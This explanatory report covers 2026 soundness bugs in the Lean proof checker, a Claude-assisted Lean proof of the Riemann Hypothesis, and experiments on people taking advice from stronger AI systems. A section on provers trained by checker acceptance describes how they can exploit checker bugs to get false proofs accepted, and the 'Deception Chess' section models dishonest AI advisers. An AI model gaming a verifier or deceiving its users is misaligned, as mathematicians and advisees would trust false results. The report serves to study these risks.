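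De Moura says that OpenAI's Lean proof passed when members of the community ran it through checkers they had built themselves, but Superinteressante reports that mathematicians still debate whether it answers the original question. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) explains that the official prize problem has several versions, and that most people mean one without an external force. A proof can therefore establish its formal statement and still leave open the problem that interests most mathematicians.

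### Correct but not understood

Even when the statement is right, a proof that nobody understands may be a disappointment. In an interview quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao said that mathematicians prize certain hard problems partly because they expect a solution to require new mathematics or a new connection between existing fields. If that is the reason for working on a problem, a proof that nobody can follow settles the question, but mathematicians don't yet learn most of what they hoped to. Torres reports that Tao now ranks AI-assisted results by how "digested" they are, from proofs that people can read to proofs that exist only in Lean.

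One reply is that correctness and understanding are separate goods, and that Lean was only meant to provide the first. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, Kontorovich says that journals evaluate whether a paper is correct and whether it is interesting, and that Lean has no bearing on the second. Lean will also certify uninteresting statements, such as 17 plus 18 equals 35. Hales values mathematics most for its consistency and its reliability in support of science, and an unreadable proof can still contribute to that.

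How much a mathematician needs to understand a proof depends on what they want from the theorem. When Kontorovich needed a routine lemma about the zeta function, he lost almost nothing by using a proof he could barely follow. Someone who wants to extend a result to a new setting usually needs to know why it is true.

People can sometimes recover the ideas behind a machine-checked proof afterwards. To write their paper, Chen and colleagues worked through AxiomProver's code, reconstructed the argument and left out the routine details. More than 1,000 of the 3,500 lines established one consequence of a classical theorem, which the paper simply cites. The team knew from the start that the proof was correct, so they didn't risk spending weeks on an argument that turned out to be wrong.

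But the proof was fairly short and used methods that specialists already knew. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite Tao's view that the bottleneck in mathematics is moving from finding arguments to verifying and explaining them and getting other mathematicians to accept them. Lean can speed up verification, but if AI systems produce accepted proofs faster than people can explain them, more theorems will be known to be true but poorly understood.

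## Two tests of proof checking in 2026

A proof checker is a computer program and can have bugs like any other. In March 2026, researchers using the language model Claude Opus 4.6 found seven ways to prove a falsehood in the proof assistant Rocq. In July, a false refutation of a famous conjecture passed both Lean and a second checker. In November, Lean and several other checkers accepted a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that no mathematician could yet explain in full.

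A soundness bug is a fault that lets a checker accept a false theorem. Even one is serious because any statement follows from a contradiction. Suppose a checker has accepted both "P" and "not P", and let Q be any statement, such as the Riemann Hypothesis or its negation. From "P", it follows that "P or Q" is true. Combined with "not P", this implies Q.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

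The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. For example, 6 leads to 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and then 1. The conjecture has been open for nearly a century, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* explains.

On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean project, made with AI assistance, that claimed to prove the conjecture false. It contained no "sorry", and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, a separate Lean proof checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the project to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour, according to their postmortem (quoted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*), and released a repaired version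 the same day.

Lean's kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. Nanoda did check that part, but it had an unrelated bug. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and it had a fix a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. The disproof used both bugs by placing an expression that the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted in the part that Lean didn't check.

Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but he couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the repair, suggested that the discoveries came so close together because AI models had become good enough to find such bugs. Other discoveries that summer fit his suggestion. According to Lean's notes for version 4.32.1 (2026), Patrick Hulin had used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a different kernel bug, which the developers fixed on 22 July. Exploiting that bug required running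 malicious code in the same process as the kernel, so it didn't affect people who checked proofs with comparator, the recommended tool for proofs from an untrusted source. The Collatz bug did affect them, according to Lean's notes for version 4.32.2 (2026).

The developers then found more to repair. Lean's notes for version 4.33.0 (2026), released on 10 August, list twelve changes to the kernel and related code. Five fix definite soundness bugs, including the two from July. Two of the five bugs affected people who used comparator without an outside checker such as nanoda. The other seven changes are mostly precautions.

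Lean 4.33.1 followed on 21 August, and its release notes (2026) describe several more faults. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found one of them with the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent then built two different exploits from that fault. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) counts three soundness issues that OpenAI reported and Lean 4.34.0 fixed, including the one Selsam found. The table compares the Collatz bug with four of the faults from the August release.

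| Fault affecting Lean's kernel | Repaired version released | What happened with other checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Missing check on part of a definition (the Collatz bug) | 28 July | An old nanoda accepted the proof through its own bug; another checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as Lean |
| Wrong test of whether an expression is a proposition | 21 August | Nanoda accepted the false proof too; lean4lean probably did not have the bug |
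| Stored results that made an answer depend on earlier questions | 21 August | Nanoda rejected both exploits |
| Memory corruption | 21 August | Nanoda was unaffected |
| Errors in an outside arithmetic library | 21 August | Checkers that do not use the library catch the errors |

A proof can also look correct because of a fault outside the kernel. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a nonsensical proof that Lean marked with its usual blue ticks. The fault was in a function for cutting up text and affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Trail of Bits found it with GPT-5.6 while testing a new method of code review.

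### Why separate checkers fail together

The case for running several checkers assumes that they rarely fail on the same proof. If two checkers each wrongly accepted one false proof in 1,000, and their failures were independent, both would accept about one false proof in a million.

Software engineers tested a similar assumption in the 1980s. They had hoped to make critical programs more reliable by asking separate teams to write the same program and comparing the results. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) cites Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, which found that such programs don't fail independently. It also cites the theory that explained why. Some inputs are hard for everyone, so separately written programs tend to fail on the same ones. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) adds that programmers with the same training or reference materials tend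 to misread a specification in the same way.

The effect can be large. Suppose that one false proof in 100 is hard to reject, that each checker wrongly accepts 10 per cent of the hard ones, and that neither accepts any others. Each checker still accepts one false proof in 1,000 overall. But both accept 10 per cent of 10 per cent of the hard ones, which is one in 10,000 of the total, or 100 times as many as independence predicts. In general,

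chance that both fail = (average failure rate)² + variance of the failure rate between inputs,

provided that the two checkers have the same failure rate on each input and fail independently once the input is fixed. The two chances are equal only if every false proof is equally hard to reject.

Lean's checkers have had both shared and separate faults. Lean4lean had the Collatz bug because its developers had adapted that part of the code from Lean's kernel. In August nanoda accepted the same bogus proof as Lean, although Bailey had written the checker separately in another language. But nanoda rejected two other exploits that Lean accepted, so running it was worthwhile.

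The Collatz disproof is harder to explain with these statistics, because the two bugs were unrelated. Few ordinary proofs would trigger either bug, let alone both. The disproof triggered both because its content was fitted to them. An attacker who can choose the proof needs only one that every checker wrongly accepts. A second checker still helps, since the attacker has to find a bug in each and exploit both in one proof.

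### A prover that searches hard

An AI prover can cause this problem without bad intentions. Developers often train provers by rewarding them when the checker accepts a proof, so a proof that exploits a bug earns the same reward as a valid one. If the statement is false, the prover can only get a proof accepted by exploiting a bug.

The share of accepted proofs that are false may rise as the problems get harder. Suppose a prover attempts 10,000 open problems and finds valid proofs for 20. If it finds an exploit in one of every 1,000 remaining attempts, it will produce about ten false proofs, a third of the proofs the checker accepts. With easier problems, it might find 5,000 valid proofs and five exploits, and only about one accepted proof in 1,000 would be false.

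Nobody knows how often a prover would find a bug in Lean while working on an ordinary theorem. OpenAI's models found Lean's bugs during tests designed to find them, so current models can do it when asked, but that is weak evidence of how often they would do it otherwise. Lean's earlier record doesn't settle the question either, because years of ordinary proofs could pass through Lean without exposing a bug like the Collatz one. That bug could be reached only by sending a definition straight to the kernel, which people who write proofs in the usual way have no reason to do. Go players similarly used KataGo for years without discovering its weakness with rings.

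### The Riemann Hypothesis in 17 million lines

The Riemann zeta function, written ζ, takes complex numbers, which have real and imaginary parts, and encodes the prime numbers. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. If the conjecture is true, the number of primes up to a given size stays as close as possible to its expected value. Thousands of published results assume the conjecture is true.

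On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who had announced the Jacobian counterexample in July, published a proof he had developed with Anthropic's model Claude. He released a four-page note and a Lean archive, but no paper. The archive has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 603 days to finish it.

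Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that the code has no comments and about 819,000 theorems and lemmas. In his note, Alpöge traces the argument to a method Stepanov used for a version of the hypothesis about curves over finite fields. The method depends on polynomials that vanish to high order at many points, and this has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge credits Claude with the idea for imitating the method, and he admits he has not mastered large parts of the argument.

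The note also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge later said this figure was a joke, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, and he described the Lean code as "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". Readers would have good reason to distrust an ordinary paper if its author talked about it this way, but such carelessness matters much less in a proof that Lean's kernel accepts.

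### How people checked the proof

Alpöge did not write the statement that he proved. It was already in Mathlib, the library of mathematics that Lean's users maintain together. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe the project that produced it. In ordinary notation, the statement is:

if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* ≠ 1 and *s* is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

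The condition *s* ≠ 1 excludes the point where the zeta function becomes infinite. Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one at 1, and the hypothesis should not depend on that value. Two separate tools, comparator and con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the one in Mathlib. Volunteers also confirmed that the copies of Mathlib's files in his archive were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

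Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of his checks. He compiled all 175,187 files without an error and found that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A text search found no "sorry" and no commands that bypass the kernel. Four of the theorems concern the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are used to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

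Volunteers also ran the proof through other checkers, with the results below.

| Checker | How it relates to Lean's kernel | Result by 22 November |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel | Official version | Accepted every module; runs on the exported proof were unfinished |
| Nanoda | Separate program in Rust | Accepted the exported proof in about 28 minutes |
| Lean4lean | Partly adapted from the official kernel | Accepted every module, five of them after a rerun with a higher step limit |
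| Con-leche | Separate, with a proof of its own correctness | Accepted the exported proof in about 3 minutes |
| Con-ron | Separate, with a proof of its own correctness | Accepted the exported proof |

The exported proof file contains only data, not the code that produced it, so checking it protects against malicious code that could interfere with the kernel, as in the bug Hulin found. A second build, in a sandbox cut off from the network and the rest of the computer, produced exactly the same export.

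On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement expressing "full confidence" in the proof (quoted in Mint, 2026). The non-profit that develops Lean endorsed it. Kevin Buzzard was more cautious and said he was waiting for comparator's complete run, which had not finished its kernel stages by the next morning.

Con-leche and con-ron address the worry about checkers more directly than nanoda does, because their developers have proved that these programs can't accept an incorrect proof. Somebody still has to check that proof with a proof assistant, so users must still trust some program. But the proof concerns one fixed program, so reviewers who examine it once can benefit every time they use the checker. The proof may not cover everything the checker depends on. For example, a proof about a program's logic wouldn't normally rule out memory corruption in the software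 that runs it.

Other programmers have used AI to build checkers in the same way. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write checkers for the answers of solvers, which security engineers use, for example, to show that no route for an attack exists. Agents wrote a specification and a proof that a simple checker met it, then a faster checker with its own proof. The agents that wrote the code couldn't change the specification after independent reviewers approved it. The work exposed soundness defects in three existing proof checkers and five solvers.

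A false proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would have had to pass five checkers soon after a summer in which people had searched them for bugs. The proof's size is also weak evidence against an exploit. A program that has derived a contradiction can prove any theorem in another line or two, so it would not need 819,000 lemmas, although somebody could hide an exploit among them. Sutherland put the chance that "anything is fishy here" at approximately zero.

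### A mistake that every checker would share

All five checkers started from the same definition of the zeta function. If that definition were wrong, they would all have confirmed a theorem about some other function. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* describes a similar failure in work on a satellite catalogue, where two supposedly independent calculations imported the same table of constants, so neither could expose an error in it. For the Riemann Hypothesis, people read Mathlib's definitions and concluded that they state the classical problem.

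A further theorem provides a useful test of those definitions. Mathematicians already knew that the Riemann Hypothesis is equivalent to Robin's inequality, which says that for every whole number *n* above 5,040,

sum of the divisors of *n* < e^γ × *n* × ln(ln *n*),

where γ is a constant of about 0.577. For *n* = 10,080, the divisors add up to 39,312, and the right-hand side is about 39,878. Volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formal proof of the connection and obtained Robin's inequality in Lean. Maier reports that the combined result passed a complete comparator run.

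A reader can confirm that the formal statement of Robin's inequality is right by checking a few elementary definitions, such as those of a divisor and a logarithm, because the inequality doesn't involve the zeta function or complex numbers. If Mathlib's version of the Riemann Hypothesis had accidentally been too weak, the volunteers should not have been able to derive the inequality from it.

### A draft that people can read

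Within hours of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on the problem for nearly 12 years without AI. The draft aimed to prove the hypothesis for Hecke L-functions, a wider family that includes the Dirichlet ones. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that Masullo's former adviser, Brian Conrad, had been reading the manuscript for months and that the two had planned another year of work. Conrad said they released it early because silence would have reinforced the belief that human creativity needs AI.

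About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the proof. He gave no details and took no position on whether the strategy could work. The draft was also unfinished. On page 522, Masullo had left himself a note to state and prove the main theorems about the zeros.

Readers could test the draft quickly because checking a reported error in a written proof is usually much easier than checking the whole proof. If an AI model raised ten objections to Masullo's argument and nine were mistaken, a specialist could still find the real one by reading ten passages. Kontorovich's problem with AI-written papers is the opposite, because a reader has to establish that a paper contains no errors.

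Even if the proof fails, the draft's readers can find the faulty step, try to repair it, or use other parts of the argument elsewhere. The Lean archive makes its theorems far more certain, but so far mathematicians can reuse little from it besides the theorems themselves. The comparison is unfair to people in one respect, since Masullo never meant to publish that version of the draft.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann Hypothesis. Its prize rules, designed for work that people can read, require publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance among mathematicians. On 22 November its website still listed the problem as unsolved, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). In December its president, Martin Bridson, said the institute had not decided whether to award Alpöge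 the prize. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that the rules dated from "a pre-AI era".

### The sceptics and the developers

*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) argues that mathematicians shouldn't place this much trust in checkers. It starts from the computer scientist Ken Thompson's 1984 argument that reading a program's source code isn't enough to justify trusting it, because the tools that turn the code into a running program could be compromised. Lean depends on many such tools, yet according to its home page, its kernel "guarantees absolute correctness".

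The paper cites the Collatz disproof as evidence that this promise is false. It also quotes Terence Tao, who called the events of 2026 the "summer of Lean soundness bugs". Once the kernel accepts a theorem, other proofs build on it, and the paper predicts that AI systems will produce so many proofs that most flaws will go unnoticed.

The paper is right about the home page. It wrongly claims that readers must also trust the hidden reasoning of the language model that wrote a proof, since the kernel never uses that reasoning. Thompson's argument applies to any software, but it is less worrying when there are separate checkers in different languages, because a compromised tool would have to affect each of them.

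In their postmortem on the Collatz episode, Lean's developers called the bug a mistake in the program, not in Lean's underlying logic. They also argued that checking with an independent kernel still works if users keep both programs up to date, because the disproof needed two separate bugs. That argument weakened in August, when nanoda and Lean accepted the same bogus proof. The developers had already promised to invest in more testing and more independent checkers.

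They can also answer the paper's point about volume. After a repair, users can run old proofs through the new version, which will reject any that relied on the bug, along with everything built on them. Nanoda checked one of the largest proofs ever written in only 28 minutes. A journal that discovered a careless referee could not so easily recheck every paper that referee had reviewed. But rechecking removes only the false proofs that rely on known bugs.

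The events of the summer can't show how many false theorems checkers have accepted in ordinary use, because the reported exploits came from people or AI systems that constructed unusual proofs. The Riemann proof is also a poor guide to ordinary practice. Dozens of people compiled it within two days and specialists read the definitions, whereas many of OpenAI's October results were still untested in mid-November. Running more checkers on those results would take little work. Finding people to read the statements is harder, especially for theorems about new objects that Mathlib doesn't define.

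## Controlled experiments on taking advice from a stronger system

Players and scientists choose when to consult a program, so nobody can observe what the same person would have done without it. In an experiment, researchers decide who gets advice and how good it is, so they can compare people alone, the system alone, and the two together.

### Worse than the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed every result as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.2 is a gap of 2 points.

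People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

Researchers choose the baseline, the better of people alone and the system alone, after seeing the results. This can make it a little too high, because some of the better scores were lucky. That bias can't explain why people and the system together beat the baseline when people were the stronger side.

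One experiment in the analysis shows the contrast well because it used the same interface, participant pool and level of AI accuracy for different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If the participants had accepted every answer from the AI, they would have scored 73 per cent on both tasks. Their overrides lowered that score by four percentage points on hotel reviews and raised it by 17 on birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The experiments don't establish this, but it is a discouraging possibility for anyone whose adviser is much stronger than they are.

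Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their earlier analysis on newer systems, using AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. The new analysis included only studies of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code, and almost none of these studies had appeared in the earlier one.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
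| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Results behind the comparison with the better of the two | 370 | 171 |

The main finding therefore also holds for a different kind of AI. But only 171 of the 1,955 results in the newer analysis came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and those experiments may be unusual. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so they can't say precisely how often the agents made mistakes. Results also varied widely between experiments in both analyses, so neither average predicts what will happen in a particular profession.

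### Radiologists and a better reader

Few of these experiments involve many professionals. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 patients. Each radiologist read some cases with the X-ray alone, some with the AI's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The main analysis covers two findings: cloudy patches in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

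No definitive test exists for most of these conditions, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the averaged judgements of five experienced chest radiologists who read every case. By this measure, the AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the participants. If one patient had a finding and another did not, the AI gave the first a higher probability about 85 per cent of the time. Combining the AI's prediction with a radiologist's judgement in the best possible way would have raised this to 88 per cent.

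When radiologists could see the AI's predictions, their own estimates moved about 18 per cent closer to them, but their average accuracy did not improve. They became more accurate when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and less accurate when it gave an intermediate probability, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

The clinical history, which the AI never saw, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4 per cent. This modestly supports the idea that an expert can contribute facts the system lacks, as in Meehl's broken-leg example. But the radiologists did poorly at combining what they knew with the AI's prediction.

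### Too little weight, and counting the same evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues describe the radiologists' behaviour with a formula that uses odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

log(reported odds) = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × log(odds from her own reading).

A radiologist who combined the information perfectly would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1 and would count only the part of the AI's evidence that her own reading did not already contain. The version that best matched the data had *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI far too little weight. In that version, they also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

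Treating one's own estimate and the AI's as independent can be misleading, as an invented case shows. Suppose 10 per cent of patients have a finding. A radiologist sees a cloudy patch and puts the chance at 60 per cent, or odds of 1.5. The AI puts it at 30 per cent, which looks like evidence for the finding because it is three times the usual rate. The AI's odds of 3/7 are about 3.9 times the usual odds of 1/9. If she multiplies her own odds by 3.9, she arrives at 85 per cent.

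But most patients without the finding have clear lungs, and the AI gives them probabilities near zero. The radiologist already knows that this patient has a cloudy patch. Suppose that among patients with such a patch, the AI gives a probability of 30 per cent twice as often when the finding is absent as when it is present. Its prediction should then halve her odds from 1.5 to 0.75, lowering her probability from 60 to 43 per cent. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, she would instead raise it to 67 per cent after seeing the prediction of a system more accurate than most of her colleagues.

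In this example, giving the AI too little weight reduces her error, since full weight would have taken her to 85 per cent. On its own, underweighting would only make her improve less than she could. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore make their judgements worse unless they also learn which part of its evidence is new.

The experiment itself showed the same pattern. When the AI gave probabilities between 20 and 60 per cent, radiologists who saw them raised their estimates on average, while an ideal reader would have lowered them. The formula describes the estimates radiologists reported, not how they thought, and the researchers had not registered this part of the analysis in advance. The formula still fits better than the alternatives they tried, including one in which radiologists underweighted the AI but allowed for the overlap.

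Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these errors, a hospital should send most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. The hospital would sort cases by the AI's probability, so it would depend on the AI being uncertain when it is likely to be wrong. KataGo would not have met that requirement in the ring attacks, because its estimates were confident but wrong.

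### Chess players with a stronger adviser

Chess experiments can test a much larger gap in ability. In *When expert advice fails to reduce the productivity gap*, tournament players evaluated positions from past games, saw the answers of a stronger or weaker adviser, and could then change their own. If players had followed high-quality advice whenever it was likely to help, the weaker ones would have raised their rate of correct answers by an average of 30 percentage points and the stronger ones by 22. In practice, the gap between the two groups did not narrow, partly because weaker players lost more by sticking to their first answers.

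Renaud Foucart, one of the researchers, says in Lancaster University's *Why don't we listen to experts?* that the best players were also the most likely to follow good advice. He suggests that they may have become strong by listening to advice. Another possibility is that strong players more easily recognise a good answer when they see it. If so, the people who most need a stronger adviser would also have the most trouble recognising one.

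INSEAD Knowledge describes an experiment by Poulidis and colleagues that compared "action signals", which recommend a particular move, with "attention signals", which only warn the player that the position needs care. The warnings gave expert players more than 70 per cent of the benefit of being told the move. Novices gained less from them, presumably because they can't find the good move even when they know there is one.

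Following a recommended move also made players do worse on what came next, although the AI's advice was highly accurate. The researchers call this the "uncharted waters" effect. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) explains that engines choose moves for a player who will continue just as well, which people often can't do. The paper proposes choosing advice by how well the person is likely to do afterwards.

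Suppose an engine's move is worth an expected score of 0.80 if the player finds a difficult follow-up, and 0.30 if she misses it. A simpler move is worth 0.60. She should play the engine's move only if she has more than a 60 per cent chance of finding the follow-up. A player who declines it may be judging her own ability correctly, and an experiment that scored her choice against the engine's would wrongly record it as under-reliance. This problem hardly arises in radiology, where the radiologist's task ends with giving an opinion.

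### Sharing each move with a partner

In hand-and-brain chess, two partners share every move. The "brain" names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the "hand" decides where to move it. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025), 21 club players chose one of these roles on every turn, and an AI partner took the other. Each played one full game against a computer opponent of about their own strength.

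The partner was Maia, a program trained to imitate human play and set to a rating of 1500, which is not superhuman. The participants' ratings ran from 400 to 2200, so Maia was far stronger than some of them and far weaker than others. Nobody told them how strong it was.

Participants switched roles on 405 of 1,167 moves. According to Stockfish, they gave up an average of 0.79 points of evaluation when they switched and 0.60 on other turns. After allowing for differences between players, the expected loss was about 29 per cent larger on switching turns. Switching may have disrupted their plans, or they may have switched when they were already confused. The positions before a switch were not measurably more critical than the others, but this does not rule out confusion, because a position can be confusing without being critical.

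The interviews are more informative about how people judge a partner they can't fully assess. One participant said an early move that lost a knight made them change their approach completely and try to leave the AI as few choices as possible. Another tested the AI by letting it pick the piece when one was under attack, to see whether it would move that piece to safety. This is a sensible way to identify a very bad partner, but it would not distinguish Maia from Stockfish, because both would usually pass.

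A third participant kept relying on the AI because they couldn't tell how good its moves were and thought it might have seen further ahead. Two others decided that the AI sometimes played badly on purpose, although its errors came only from imitating people.

Participants rated their trust in the AI at 3.0 on average, on a scale from 0 to 6. Those who won rated it at 3.4 and the rest at 2.4. With so few players, that difference could easily be due to chance, but if people did base their trust on the result of a single game, it would be poorly calibrated. Despite their low trust, participants still let the AI make important decisions, such as choosing the type of piece, which it did on 52 per cent of moves.

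### Grandmasters and AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a stronger chess system, that the grandmasters could later use without its help. The researchers searched AlphaZero's neural network for patterns of internal activity that distinguish the lines it chooses from inferior ones, and called these patterns concepts. They kept the concepts that another network could learn from examples and that seemed to go beyond what human games contain, then found chess positions to illustrate each one.

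*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on Lichess, describes an experiment with four of the world's best chess players: Vladimir Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked through 36 to 48 puzzles. They first tried some unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four scored higher on the last set than on the first.

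The new positions make this a better test of understanding than the Go records, because the players couldn't succeed by remembering the moves they had just seen. But the evidence is thin. If a grandmaster attempted 12 puzzles before studying and 12 after, and usually got about half right, luck alone would typically shift the score by around 20 percentage points. If none of the four grandmasters had learned anything, and each was equally likely to go up or down, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance that all of them improved. Warming up could also explain some of the gain. In the later journal version, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) call the human study preliminary and the result a proof of concept.

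As in the Go studies, the program set the standard, since the correct answer was the move AlphaZero chose. The scores therefore measure how well the players learned to predict AlphaZero. Predicting a program better helps a player judge its advice, but the study did not test whether any of the four became better at knowing when to reject it.

### Advisers who lie

The advisers in all these experiments were trying to help, or at least not trying to do harm. In 2023 a group of online volunteers began a series of games called *Deception Chess* to model people taking advice from AI systems that may be dishonest. In the first game, a player with three human advisers faced the engine Komodo 12. One adviser was honest and two were trying to make him lose. Someone outside the game had assigned these roles at random, and the player did not know who had which.

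The player's own judgement gives him some protection against deceptive advice. One deceptive adviser later recalled suggesting a king move that the player and both other advisers immediately thought was terrible. The adviser felt he couldn't withdraw it without giving himself away. Deceptive advisers therefore have to look for moves that are bad for reasons the player can't see, and the stronger they are relative to the player, the more such moves they have to choose from. The player can ask advisers to explain their suggestions, but deceptive advisers can give false explanations.

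There were too few games to measure how much deception lowers the player's chance of winning. The player was also meant to be weaker than his opponent, so a loss would not show that the lies had worked. A better experiment would compare games with some dishonest advisers to games with only honest ones. If the player won 70 per cent of games with honest advice and 40 per cent with deception, the organisers would need about 40 games of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Even for one game, it was difficult to find four people who were free at the same time.

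### Expertise, explanations and confidence

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether expertise helps people use advice. Strong chess players followed good advice more readily than weaker players and benefited more from a bare warning. Among radiologists, Agarwal and colleagues cite later work in which neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit from the AI. The chess samples ranged from casual to highly rated players, while the radiologists were all qualified professionals, so their skill varied less and any effect of it would be harder to detect. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a 2026 analysis in which radiologists who judged their own accuracy better gained more from the AI, which makes sense because knowing how often you are right helps you decide when to defer.

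In the 2024 meta-analysis, explanations made no significant difference to how well people with AI performed relative to people alone, or relative to the better of the person and the AI working alone. The 2026 analysis links explanations to larger gains over people alone. These results may conflict less than they seem to, because when the AI is stronger, anything that persuades people to follow it more often will improve their scores, even if they follow its wrong answers just as readily. To show that explanations improve judgement, researchers would need to find that people accepted more right answers without accepting more wrong ones. The explanations in the newer studies also came from generative AI, and the experiments that included them may have differed in other ways.

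Showing people the AI's confidence did not significantly help in the 2024 analysis either. The radiology experiment suggests that this average might hide differences between levels of confidence. The AI there gave its prediction as a probability, and middling probabilities did harm, although radiologists should have taken them as a reason to rely on their own reading.

Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that human-AI combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had fixed such a division in advance, and their average gain could have been due to chance. Dividing the work may help because people then don't have to judge a stronger system's answers case by case. But the 2026 result is also a correlation, and researchers may choose to divide only tasks that split easily.

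### Practice and stakes

Outside the AlphaZero study, almost none of the people in these experiments were among the best in their field. They also had little at stake. Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists a chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy, which did not significantly change the results. The radiologists were also about as accurate as those who had originally read the same X-rays for real patients, so the low stakes probably didn't make them careless. A chess player might still respond differently in a title match than in a laboratory.

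Lack of practice is harder to dismiss, because most participants use an unfamiliar system for a few sessions, while professionals may work with the same one for years. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI tool that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots that the AI flagged at first, and 12 per cent by the second year.

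This was not an experiment, and the drop has at least two explanations. The radiologists may have learned that the tool was usually right, or they may have stopped looking as carefully. Patient mortality did not change, but it is too crude a measure to show which explanation is right, because few patients would have died because of a single disputed scan. Independent experts could settle the question by rereading a sample of the disputed scans from each year without knowing what the AI had said. If radiologists had learned when to trust the tool, the suspected clots they still rejected in the second year should have been false alarms more often than before.

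## Experiments on learning where a strong system fails

If the radiologists who came to accept more of the AI's findings had learned which kinds of scan it misreads, their growing trust was justified. Several experiments test whether people can learn this about a system, from experience or from instruction. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call the dividing line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. They define it as a function

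*f*(*x*, *h*(*x*)) = true if the system's answer *h*(*x*) to case *x* is right, and false otherwise.

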